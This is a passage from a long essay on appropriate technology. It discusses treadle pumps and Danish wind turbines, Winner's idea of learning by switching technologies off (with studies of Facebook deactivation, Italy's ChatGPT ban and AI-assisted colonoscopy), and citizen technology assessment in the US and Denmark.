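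Polak also wrote that, as far as he knew, only a handful of the movement's tools had reached more than 10,000 people who needed them. His own organisation sold tools, so he had an interest in saying this, and nobody seems to have made a proper count. His explanation fits the movement's aid branch better than its American branch, because plenty of American customers could afford a solar heater, and Neiman Marcus offered urban windmills at 16,000 dollars each in its 1977 Christmas catalogue. The market also doesn't explain which organisations survived, since Practical Action, the most successful of the old ones, has depended heavily on donations.

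### Who owns the digester?

Critics on the left thought the movement had focused on tools and ignored who owned them. Dickson (1981) argued in *The Politics of Alternative Technology* that multinational companies and rich governments had begun to welcome appropriate technology because it left private control of production intact. An official in the circle of the Trilateral Commission, a group of business and political leaders from rich countries, praised it for stimulating local enterprise, and Dickson took this to mean capitalism on a smaller scale. Ricardo Navarro, who ran an appropriate technology centre in El Salvador, wrote in the same magazine that no technology could be appropriate within an inappropriate economic system. He still favoured pilot projects, provided that people did not mistake them for a cure.

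This criticism is only partly fair to Schumacher himself. Varma says in *E. F. Schumacher* that Schumacher located the problem in the means of production, not in capitalist ownership, and so saw no solution in socialism. Yet one of the four parts of *Small is Beautiful* is about organisation and ownership, and it includes a chapter on new patterns of ownership. Schumacher's followers read those chapters less than the ones about tools.

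Biogas digesters, which turn cow dung into cooking gas, were a practical test of appropriate technology in India. Small ones suit a single household. Willoughby's *Technology Choice* (1990) cites work by A. K. N. Reddy and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, who found that small digesters widened the gap between landowners and poor peasants where a few families owned most of the land. This was probably because a digester needs dung from several cattle, which poor families did not have. Reddy's group thought the poor would gain most from larger digesters that groups of peasants owned together.

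In the Indian case, the bigger digester was the fairer one, which is a serious problem for the slogan "small is beautiful." Willoughby concluded that advocates should define appropriate technology by how well a tool fits its surroundings, including who owns what, rather than by its size. But the Indian case does not show that ownership caused the movement to collapse, because a digester can widen inequality and still sell very well.

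Outside the democracies, politics could affect the movement much more directly. *Technology For Autonomy And Resistance*, a study of the movement in South America in the 1970s and 1980s, describes political repression, scarce funding and uninterested scientific institutions.

### A pump worked by walking

The treadle pump succeeded on a large scale. Gunnar Barnes, a Norwegian engineer working for a Lutheran aid programme in northern Bangladesh, developed it around 1980. The user steps up and down on two bamboo poles, which work a pair of pistons that suck water from a shallow well. The pump suits Bangladesh because groundwater there often lies only a few metres down. One person can irrigate perhaps half an acre in the dry season, when the field would otherwise grow little or nothing.

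Polak's organisation began promoting the pump in the mid-1980s. Small local workshops made the pumps, village dealers sold them, and drillers sank the wells, each for a profit. The organisation checked quality and advertised through travelling singers and a feature film in which a treadle pump helps a poor couple to marry. By 2010, according to Polak, a pump cost 25 dollars including the well, and farmers had bought more than 2.5 million.

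Sales show demand for the pump but don't measure its effect on income. In 2000 Tushaar Shah and colleagues at the International Water Management Institute studied users in Bangladesh, eastern India and Nepal. They estimated that a pump raised a household's net income by about 100 dollars a year on average, so it usually paid for itself within a year. Some families grew vegetables for the market and earned several times as much. The farmers who bought pumps were probably more enterprising than other farmers, which may inflate the estimate, but the pump was so cheap that it would have been worth buying even if it had earned a quarter as much.

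The pump also meant its owners no longer had to buy water from richer neighbours with diesel engines. Landless people gained less, mainly extra days of paid work, so the left's point about ownership applies here too. Many farmers later switched to small diesel pumps as these became cheaper. Schumacher would hardly have called that a failure, since he wanted poor people to advance in steps they could afford.

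Polak's account of the pump needs one correction, because a well-intentioned tinkerer at a charity invented it and donors paid for much of the advertising. Both the design and the selling were necessary, and the private market supplied only part of the selling.

Winner's objection, however, hardly applies to the treadle pump. The pump was a better tool, and it spread without a political fight because farmers drew the water from under their own fields and needed nobody's permission. Feeding electricity from a windmill into the public grid does require permission.

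### Denmark's small turbines

Denmark imported almost all its energy when oil prices rose in 1973, and its utilities wanted to build nuclear power stations. Opponents wanted wind power instead, and could draw on a 200-kilowatt turbine at Gedser that the engineer Johannes Juul had built for a utility in 1957. The three-bladed turbine was simple and sturdy, and had run for about ten years before cheap oil made it uneconomic. Winner accused the Americans of failing to look for abandoned alternatives of this kind.

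In the mid-1970s Christian Riisager, a carpenter, built a similar but much smaller turbine in his garden, using ordinary industrial parts, and connected it to the grid. He later sold dozens. Blacksmiths and makers of farm machinery followed. One of these makers, Vestas, started selling turbines in 1979, based on a design by a blacksmith and Henrik Stiesdal, a young amateur. Teachers and students at Tvind, a group of schools in western Denmark, built a two-megawatt turbine that was for a time the largest in the world and was still running more than forty years later.

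Three institutions turned this tinkering into an industry.

- The owners of turbines formed an association in 1978. It published monthly figures for how much electricity each model produced and what had broken, so buyers could avoid the bad ones. After storms destroyed several turbines, it pressed makers to fit a second, independent brake.
- A test station opened at the Risø research laboratory in the same year. Its engineers measured turbines, helped small firms to correct their designs, and decided which models were safe.
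- From 1979 the state paid 30 per cent of the price of a turbine, but only for models that Risø had approved. It reduced the subsidy as turbines improved and ended it in 1989.

The American devices that Winner saw had none of this. Their builders announced them before they worked, and no one was responsible for warning the next buyer. In Denmark, a maker heard about a cracked blade from customers, the test station and the association's magazine, and had to fix it to stay in business.

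The United States and Germany built very large turbines instead. Between 1975 and 1988 the American government spent more than 400 million dollars on wind research, about twenty times as much as the Danish government. Much of it went to aerospace companies for designs with two light blades. One turbine in North Carolina annoyed people living nearby with low-frequency noise and closed within about two years. Germany's Growian, a three-megawatt machine with a rotor 100 metres across, started up in 1983 and ran for only about 420 hours before its owners abandoned it in 1987. None of these designs led to an important commercial product.

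The research programmes' mistake was trying to go straight to the final machine by calculation, before anyone understood the loads on a large rotor well enough. Size alone was not the problem, since the Tvind turbine was nearly as big. The Danish firms sold small machines, found out what broke, and made the next model slightly larger. When tax credits set off a boom in Californian wind farms in the early 1980s, Danish turbines soon took about half of the market because they were more reliable. But the firms depended heavily on governments. The credits expired at the end of 1985, and Vestas was among the companies that went bankrupt the next year. Its wind business restarted under new ownership.

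The Danes also fought the political battle that Winner thought the Americans had avoided. The utilities owned the grid and were reluctant to pay small producers well. The turbine owners' association bargained with the utilities and lobbied parliament. A 1984 deal gave turbine owners a set share of the retail price and help with the cost of connection. When the deal broke down, parliament wrote similar terms into law in 1992. Parliament had already dropped nuclear power from the national plans in 1985, after more than ten years of campaigning against it.

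The campaigners had an unusual advantage because many voters owned turbines. Most of the early turbines belonged to farmers or to local co-operatives, whose members had to live nearby. By the end of the century, well over 100,000 Danish households held shares in turbines. A minister who cut the price paid for wind power would have reduced the incomes of people in almost every rural constituency. The governor who closed California's office, by contrast, upset hardly anyone outside it.

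### Do giant turbines count?

Wind now supplies more than half of Denmark's electricity, but the turbines are very different from Riisager's. A large offshore model from Vestas has a capacity of 15 megawatts, almost 700 times that of his 22-kilowatt machine, and a rotor 236 metres across. It needs special ships for installation and specialists for repairs. An offshore wind farm also costs more per worker than a coal mine did, so by Schumacher's measure it is even further from a £100 technology.

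Ownership has changed as well. As turbines grew, a village could no longer pay for one. Around 2000 the government lifted the rules that had kept ownership local, and large energy companies became the main developers. Some co-operatives adapted. At Middelgrunden, just outside Copenhagen's harbour, more than 8,000 people bought shares in half of a wind farm with twenty large turbines. From 2009 developers on land had to offer at least a fifth of each project to local residents. In 2020 the government replaced this requirement with payments to neighbours, which compensate them for living near a turbine but give them no vote on how it is run.

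The small workshops advanced clean energy further than their founders could reasonably have hoped. The aerospace programmes probably would not have got there as soon, since they had far more money and failed. The workshops' success at keeping production under local control lasted about twenty-five years and then faded, without any defeat that campaigners could have rallied against. As turbines grew larger, their electricity became cheaper, but they became harder for a village to own.

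But size alone did not cause the loss of local control. Middelgrunden's turbines were among the largest of their day, and thousands of ordinary people owned them. A giant turbine in a windy country with a strong grid and a tradition of co-operatives would pass Willoughby's test of whether a tool fits its surroundings. Denmark's ownership rules had kept control local, and parliament could have rewritten them for larger turbines instead of dropping them.

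Winner raised the same issue about solar cells in another essay in his 1986 book, when the cells were still too expensive for general use. He asked whether they would go on rooftops, in neighbourhood systems or in large central farms, and predicted that the big companies buying up the industry would choose central farms. Companies did build enormous solar farms, but in Australia about one house in three now has its own panels. Most of those households still rely on the grid at night, so they depend on whoever sets its prices and rules.

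## What can be learned by switching a technology off?

Solar panels, treadle pumps and small turbines add to the technology people already have. At the end of his 1977 book, Winner argued that such additions were not enough, because the old systems would still be there. He considered four remedies then in circulation. The social critic Paul Goodman wanted people to judge technology by moral standards such as prudence. The anarchist Murray Bookchin outlined a "liberatory" technology, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse defended utopian thinking, and Ellul put his trust in the defiant individual. Winner granted that each offered something, but thought they seemed trivial compared with the size of the problem.

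He also listed some design rules of his own:

- The people who will use a technology, or live with its effects, should take part in planning, building and running it.
- Non-experts should be able to understand it.
- People should be able to change it later, so that it does not fix their way of life permanently.
- A technology that makes people more dependent is worse than one that makes them less so.

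He also hoped people would regain the ability to judge whether a means suits the occasion, and to turn down a device even when it has some narrow use.

Winner then doubted his own rules and suggested that he might be using "my hat as a megaphone". Existing technologies already take up land, money and people's habits, and rules for new designs do not change that. He was right about this, since a city could adopt all four rules and still have its motorways. The counterculture of the late 1960s had ignored the problem. Its members changed their clothes, music and language, but the systems they lived by stayed the same, and managers soon wore bell-bottoms too. Winner also thought that nobody knew how to design a different kind of technology, even with the best intentions. The Danish turbine makers later learned how by building and repairing turbines, which suggests he was too pessimistic.

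### Disconnection as a method

Winner took his alternative from an unlikely source, Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist and firm believer in progress. Seaborg had written that technology is a human construction and that people can tear it down or modify it "at will". Winner called this almost pure fantasy, because in practice hardly anyone dismantles a system that works. But he thought people should try dismantling systems to find out what they do, a method he called epistemological Luddism.

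Winner expected people to learn from switching a technology off because he saw technology as a "license to forget". People install a water supply so that they can stop thinking about water, and after some years they forget how much of their life depends on it, until the tap runs dry. Winner wanted them to learn this deliberately, and he described three ways to do it.

A group could agree to give up a car, a television or a telephone for a time. Winner expected its members to feel something like an addict's withdrawal, and he wanted them to record the needs, habits and discomforts that emerged. They would then decide whether to start using the device again, and on what terms.

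Winner suggested that people who wanted to reform a factory, a school or a public agency could disconnect an important link in it and study what happened. He admitted that the result would probably be chaos, but he thought open confusion was better than the hidden confusion on which many institutions already ran. He also thought it would force people to ask what the institution was for.

Finally, a society could choose not to repair systems as they broke down. Winner considered this option, which required no direct action, by far the most significant. Cities were spending heavily to prop up freeways and suburbs and counting the expense as growth. He suggested they let some of these systems fail and look for something different.

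Winner proposed only to unplug technologies, not to smash them, and he ruled out any act that would endanger life or safety. He had some sympathy for the original Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In his account, they asked whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. As far as he could tell, there had never been any epistemological Luddites, except perhaps Goodman on occasion. Amish districts come fairly close, though they watch a member try a new device instead of taking away an old one.

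Winner later tried the method on a small scale. For years he asked his students to go without a technology they relied on for a week and write down what happened. In *Epistemological Luddism*, the philosopher Nordmann (2021) quotes an interview in which Winner recommends such "tiny, modest steps" to anyone who wants to redesign society. Nordmann thinks the experience itself is what matters. Someone who walks through a city built for drivers sees both the walker's world and the driver's at once, and can no longer take either for granted. He borrows Walter Benjamin's term "dialectical image" for this, and describes the coronavirus pandemic as a vast, involuntary version of the experiment.

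If Nordmann is right, epistemological Luddism needs no statistics, because a student who notices how often she reaches for her phone has already learned something. But her experience does not show whether other people would notice the same thing, or whether she is better off without the phone. Economists and doctors, mostly without having heard of Winner's term, have since run studies in which people disconnect, and these can answer such questions.

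### Six weeks without Facebook

The largest of these took place before the 2020 American presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent 150 dollars to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others received 25 dollars to stay off for only the first week. Meta, which owns both platforms, switched the accounts off and helped to run the study, but it could not block publication.

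After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into an index and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people vary. Six weeks without Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The average psychological intervention in one large review improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

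The effects may be small because the platforms matter little to people's mood, or because participants replaced them with other apps. The researchers tracked some participants' phones and found that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with other apps, not with life offline. Earlier studies had asked people how they spent the extra time, but their answers had not made this clear. Winner's students, who relied on written notes, could easily have missed it too.

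This suggests that many participants depended less on Instagram than on having something to look at, so a Luddite who wanted to learn about that habit would have to disconnect the phone rather than just the app.

The trial also could not detect the withdrawal that interested Winner most. Both groups spent the first week off the platform, and the final survey asked about a period that began after that week, so the result would not have included any restlessness in the first few days. The design was sensible for the researchers' purpose because it gave everyone the experience of quitting and made the two groups more comparable. Participants could also keep using Messenger and WhatsApp, so they lost the feed but could still write to their friends.

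*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) reports from the same trials that people who left either platform also took less part in politics, mainly online. Some of this drop must be automatic, since nobody can share a political post from a closed account. It is still a loss for anyone who valued the activity, and a survey of happiness alone would not have detected it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

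At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned about four weeks later, after the chatbot's maker, OpenAI, responded. The block was an unplanned experiment that cut off a whole country at once. Because programmers leave a public record of their work on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, economists could compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries, before and after the block.

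The studies reached three different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) was published while the ban was still in force. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Other measures of their activity did not change significantly. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can bypass such blocks, rose at the same time. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost more time to finding a way round the ban than to working without the tool.

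Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared the output of more than 36,000 people in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. Experienced programmers closed fewer issues, which are reports of faults and requests for changes. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with wrong answers, or it may simply have distracted them.

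*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then studied 88,022 users over four months, which included the whole ban and the four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6 per cent more. Beginners gained the most productivity from the tool, which is the opposite of what the four-day comparison suggests.

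The longer study is probably the better guide. Bonabi and colleagues point out that software work runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so a few days can miss most of the effect. A programmer who loses a tool on Monday can put off the hard problem until Friday and look as productive as ever. The shorter study also used a rough measure of experience, the age of a person's GitHub account. The drawback of a longer window is that more can happen in Italy that does not happen in France or Portugal.

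None of the three papers could identify who had used ChatGPT before the ban. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes this criticism of Kreitmeir and Raschky's work, and adds that some users may have evaded the ban. Both problems hide part of the effect. If only a third of Italian programmers had been using ChatGPT, an average loss of 6.4 per cent across all programmers would mean a loss of about 19 per cent for each user. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, also remained available.

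The ban came less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when few people can have organised their work around it, so it is a poor guide to how programmers would manage without it today. Even so, many Italians' first reaction was to look for a way to regain access. By Winner's standards, that reaction is evidence of dependence, regardless of how the ban affected their output.

### Doctors on their days without AI

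The Italian ban took a new tool away from people who had learned to work without it. A group of Polish clinics provided evidence on a more worrying possibility, that people lose an older skill while they use a new tool.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and it switched on or off automatically according to the date. This was close to Winner's idea of disconnecting one link in an institution. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after.

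The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and become less attentive when it was off.

A Norwegian trial, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, got a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that does not need a laboratory test, so the two countries' rates are not directly comparable. The changes within each row are still informative.

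| Share of examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either Norwegian group. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they did not clearly keep that advantage once the AI was gone.

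The Polish result is weaker than the headline figure suggests, because the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. They then carried out nearly twice as many of these examinations as before, possibly on a different mix of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season might also have affected the result.

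The rate on days *with* AI is the most puzzling figure, because it was also lower than the original rate, though not significantly. The doctors may have become less attentive on all days, and the software only partly made up for it. Or the patients may have changed, so that there was less to find, and the software helped about as much as it usually does. The Polish figures fit both explanations.

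The Norwegian figures do not rule out a loss either. Their margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent. These doctors also found no more with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once the tool is gone.

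If so, a long break from AI might restore a skill that scattered AI-free days do not, since the Polish doctors had such days all along. Neither study tested this directly. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, said in Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet.

The Polish study also shows a problem with Winner's method. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI would have concluded that the software raised detection by three percentage points. The possible loss was visible because the clinics had records from before the software arrived. Winner wanted to disconnect cars, telephones and televisions, and nobody has a comparable record for these. A person who gives up a car for a month learns what life without one is like now, but not how well they would have managed in a town that had never adapted to cars.

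### Outages and lonely users

An unplanned failure can also serve as a test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of a call centre where an AI assistant helped staff answer customers. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned from it, whereas the opposite seemed to happen in Poland.

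The type of help may explain the difference. A call-centre worker can remember a suggested answer and use it with the next customer, but a box around a polyp only shows a doctor where to look, which leaves little to remember. This fits the less experienced Norwegians, who improved with the software but did not clearly stay better without it. The explanation is only a guess from three very different workplaces, but employers could test it cheaply by recording what happens in each outage.

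Researchers have recently begun to ask people to give up AI assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 625 people who used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day. Some agreed to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the others for one day, and a browser extension blocked the sites. After the longer break, people felt less lonely and socialised more, perhaps because they took some of their questions to friends and colleagues instead.

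This is the kind of discovery Winner hoped for. An employer studying what ChatGPT does for its staff would probably measure how much work they finish, and would have no reason to ask whom they talk to. But the finding comes from people who were willing to go two weeks without an assistant for 40 dollars a week. Those who could not imagine doing so did not take part, and their dependence matters most. The Facebook trial had the same problem, since it included only people who would leave for 25 dollars a week.

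*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) comes closer to Winner's original procedure. Knowledge workers kept a diary during four days without language models and then gave interviews. In a diary, people can record awkward moments that researchers would not think to ask about in a survey. But the Italian comparison that missed most of the effect also lasted four days.

### When one person leaves, and when everyone does

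In most of these trials, individuals stopped using the technology while the people around them continued. Allcott and colleagues say that the results might differ if many users left at once. In the collective-trap experiment, TikTok users wanted money to quit alone but would pay for everyone to quit, which suggests that the difference can be large enough to reverse the result.

The same applies to older technologies. A Houston household that gives up its car for a month will learn that the shops are far away and the buses are slow, but not what Houston would be like if half the city did the same, because nobody will open a nearby grocery to serve one household. Even if everyone in Houston stopped driving for the month, a grocer would need longer than that to find premises. A short disconnection therefore makes some technologies look more necessary than they would be once people had adapted.

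Switching a technology off can also make it look less necessary than it is, because people can live for a while on what they have stored up, such as food in the freezer, goodwill among colleagues or an older skill. A hospital that switches off its electronic records for a day relies on nurses who remember the paper forms. The same test could go much worse ten years later, because those nurses will have retired.

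### Systems that nobody can safely stop

Winner's rule against endangering anyone is hard to reconcile with his favourite form of Luddism. He listed centralised water supply, power and sewers, along with the freeways, among the systems that society was propping up. A city that let its sewers fail in order to learn from it would soon have an epidemic. In 1977 he did not explain how to tell which systems a society can safely leave broken.

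Switching a technology off is hardest where it would teach the most. People can easily switch off a technology that matters little, but they learn little from doing so. Switching off a power grid would teach them far more, but it would kill someone. The danger also grows as people come to depend on a technology, so the best time to run the test is early, when few people see any need for it.

Partial disconnections avoid some of this. The Polish clinics could switch off their software because an examination without AI was still accepted medical practice. Airlines do something similar with autopilots. In 2013 the American aviation regulator noticed an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The pilots can practise at little risk because the autopilot is still available. Passengers would not accept a test in which the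 airline removed it entirely.

### A freeway that San Francisco did not repair

Winner wanted the people who had gone without a technology to decide what to do about it, so measuring the effects of disconnection was not enough. Most of the trials left out this decision. Meta automatically restored the Facebook accounts on a preset date, and Italians got ChatGPT back once OpenAI had addressed the regulator's privacy complaints. Nobody asked either group to discuss what it had noticed or to choose the terms for the technology's return.

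San Francisco came much closer to what he had in mind, though by accident. The Embarcadero Freeway, an elevated double-deck road, cut the city off from its waterfront. In 1986 voters rejected a plan to demolish it, partly because they feared the traffic. Three years later an earthquake damaged the road badly enough to close it. The state was prepared to repair it, but the city's board of supervisors narrowly voted to demolish it, and work began in 1991. A boulevard with a tram line eventually took its place.

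Unlike the trials, the closure affected every driver at once, and it lasted for more than a year before demolition began, so people had time to find other routes. They could then judge the city without the road from experience, rather than having to imagine it as they had in 1986. But many merchants in Chinatown had relied on customers who came by the freeway, and their anger at the decision helped to defeat the mayor, Art Agnos, at the next election.

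It was also an easier case than most, because protesters had stopped the freeway decades earlier, before it reached the Golden Gate Bridge, leaving a short spur that the rest of the network could do without.

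## Does giving citizens a voice in technology assessment change decisions?

San Francisco's supervisors voted on the Embarcadero Freeway after the city had already lived without it for a while. Governments rarely get such a trial. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, is meant to give them some of the same knowledge before they commit themselves. Richard Sclove, an American campaigner, wants ordinary citizens to take part in this work. His *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) calls Mumford in effect the leading American practitioner of his day, although Mumford had no office, budget or client. The first public body to assess technologies on a large scale left the work to experts.

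### An office of experts

The United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, after members had complained for years that they had to judge technical proposals from the president's agencies with little advice except from those agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a senator who objected in 1963 that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. Mumford had much the same complaint, but the senator wanted Congress to hire its own experts.

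A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the work. Staff wrote the reports with help from contractors and a panel of outside advisers. The reports set out options for Congress without recommending any. In 23 years the office produced about 750 reports and papers. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, and Sclove cites one study that helped the government save more than $500 million.

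Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after Republicans had won control of both houses and promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who led the subcommittee that set its budget, admitted that the office had done a good job but argued that other agencies could do the same work. An older complaint was that reports typically took two years and sometimes arrived after Congress had voted. Some conservatives had also long thought the office was biased, especially after it published a sceptical study of President Reagan's planned missile shield. A plan to move a smaller version of the office into the Congressional Research Service failed.

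Sclove adds that the office had few defenders because it had worked only for Congress and had never built public support. California's Office of Appropriate Technology had closed just as quietly. Congress never repealed the law that created the assessment office, and its audit agency has since taken over part of the job, completing 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019.

Sclove's main criticism is that the office left citizens out. A former staff member called this "outrageous", since the office regularly consulted industry, unions and environmental groups. Sclove replies that such groups leave out concerns that nobody has organised around. He imagines a study decades ago of window screens, air conditioning, private cars and suburban streets without pavements. The consumer group would ask about prices, the union about jobs and the environmentalists about pollution, but nobody would point out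 that all four together might stop neighbours from talking to one another.

The example is invented, and Sclove concedes that lay participation does not guarantee that anyone will notice such effects. But he also found that only one of the office's 41 publications in 1994 looked broadly at how different kinds of technology affect each other, so the others would have had little room for an analysis like Winner's account of the car.

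### How a consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology, founded in 1986, advised parliament on technology and had a duty to encourage public debate. According to *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005), the board adapted an American procedure from 1977 in which medical experts met to agree on the merits of a new treatment. In the Danish version, which the board first used in 1987, lay people reached the verdict after hearing evidence from experts.

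The board first chose a topic that mattered to the public and that parliament would soon have to consider. It avoided very narrow subjects, such as the toxicity of one chemical, and very broad ones, such as a national environmental strategy. A steering committee then supervised the project. The committee might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a campaign group.

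To find a lay panel, the board advertised in newspapers or wrote to about 2,000 people chosen at random. Between 100 and 200 usually replied with a letter about themselves. The board then picked about 15 of them, of different ages, backgrounds and occupations, who had no special knowledge of the topic or stake in it. They were not a random sample of Danes, since all of them had volunteered.

The panel met for two weekends to read background papers and write its questions, and the board recruited experts who could answer them. A four-day public conference followed in the parliament building. Each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes on the first day, and on the second the panel cross-examined them and then dismissed them. The panel spent the rest of that day and the next writing a report, usually 15 to 30 pages long, on where its members agreed and where they still differed. On the last morning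 the experts could correct only factual errors, and the panel then presented the report to the press.

*The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation, stresses that panels are supposed to reach agreement by discussion, without bargaining or a majority vote. Panels could draw careful distinctions in their reports. A 1992 panel on genetically engineered animals feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals as objects, and that modified animals might displace wild species. Yet it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping modified cows in a fenced field.

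A conference of this kind cost about 290,000 dollars, less than half the price of even a cheap study by the American office. Afterwards the board publicised the report and paid for local discussions, including more than 600 on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, parliament and the parties were expected to respond but had no legal duty to do so.

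### What the Danish parliament did with the advice

Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing three decisions. Parliament limited the use of genetic screening by employers and insurers, left genetically modified animals out of the first national biotechnology research programme, and banned the irradiation of all food except dry spices. Goodin and Dryzek cite the same examples but warn that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive, since the government might have chosen these policies anyway.

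Horst and Irwin (2010) are more sceptical. In *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, they looked at two decades of Danish practice and found it very hard to identify any recommendation that had gone directly into policy. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the early years were unusual. Denmark then had a minority government, and opposition parties often outvoted it on environmental questions. A lay panel's report could have given those parties a good argument for measures they already had the votes to pass.

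Simon Joss made the most direct attempt to measure the influence of citizen panels. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998), he surveyed members of the Danish parliament, interviewed some of them at length, and commissioned an opinion poll. Sclove reports that the politicians were generally appreciative and that several pulled conference reports off their office shelves during the interviews. About 35 per cent of the public had heard of the conferences by 1995. Joss concluded that citizen panels can help elected bodies assess technology but cannot replace them, and that the panels work best where civil society is strong and articulate.

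Politicians are unlikely to tell an interviewer that they ignore citizens, so their appreciation is weak evidence. The reports on the shelves are better evidence that some members used them, but they don't show that anyone changed a vote. The level of public awareness is impressive for an organisation with a staff of about 12 and a yearly subsidy that the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology* puts at about 13 million kroner, or 1.7 million dollars.

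Companies may have paid attention too. In the early 1990s a panel condemned redesigning animals to suit factory farming but supported genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. Sclove reports that the Danish biotechnology firm Novo Nordisk then reconsidered its research strategy. The firm had a commercial reason, since the panel had given it an early idea of what customers would accept.

Other countries copied the format with different results. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. In Denmark the conference was a normal part of policymaking. French officials used theirs to help manage a controversy, and people outside the American government used theirs mainly to press their case. A country can adopt the procedure in a few months, but doing so does not make its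 parliament expect to respond to the report.

### A lay panel questions the economists

In May 2003 the Danish board held a conference on environmental economics, which puts a money value on things like clean air and wildlife so that governments can compare costs with benefits. The subject was already political. A new right-of-centre government had promised "more environment for money", cut environmental spending, and set up an institute for such calculations, led by Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician known for disputing environmentalists' claims.

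Blok (2007) attended the conference and analysed its documents for *Experts on public trial*. Nine of the 19 experts were economists, and they did not do well. An environmental sociologist suggested a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the percentage by which economists mark down future costs and benefits for each year of delay, so at zero a flood in 2103 would count as much as one in 2003. The economists could not accept this, but their arguments against it revealed how much they disagreed about the right rate. They saw the choice of rate as a technical matter, but the citizens realised that someone could change a study's result by choosing a convenient rate, and they asked for an agreed standard.

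The panel accepted environmental economics as a useful tool, provided that analysts always stated their uncertainties publicly, researchers from other fields helped to design and check the studies, and politicians set the goals. It summed up its view as "money isn't everything—our environment is precious". The board's project coordinator told Blok that its members had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. Some economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen.

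In other ways the experts kept their authority. The background material opened with the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential, and the board asked about its strengths and weaknesses instead of whether Denmark should use it at all, so rejecting it would have looked naive. The panel also wanted more kinds of scientist to check the economists' work, but did not ask for lay people to do so. Organisers elsewhere have had a similar influence. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two conferences held in 1998 and finds that their democratic content depended heavily on how the organisers framed the issue.

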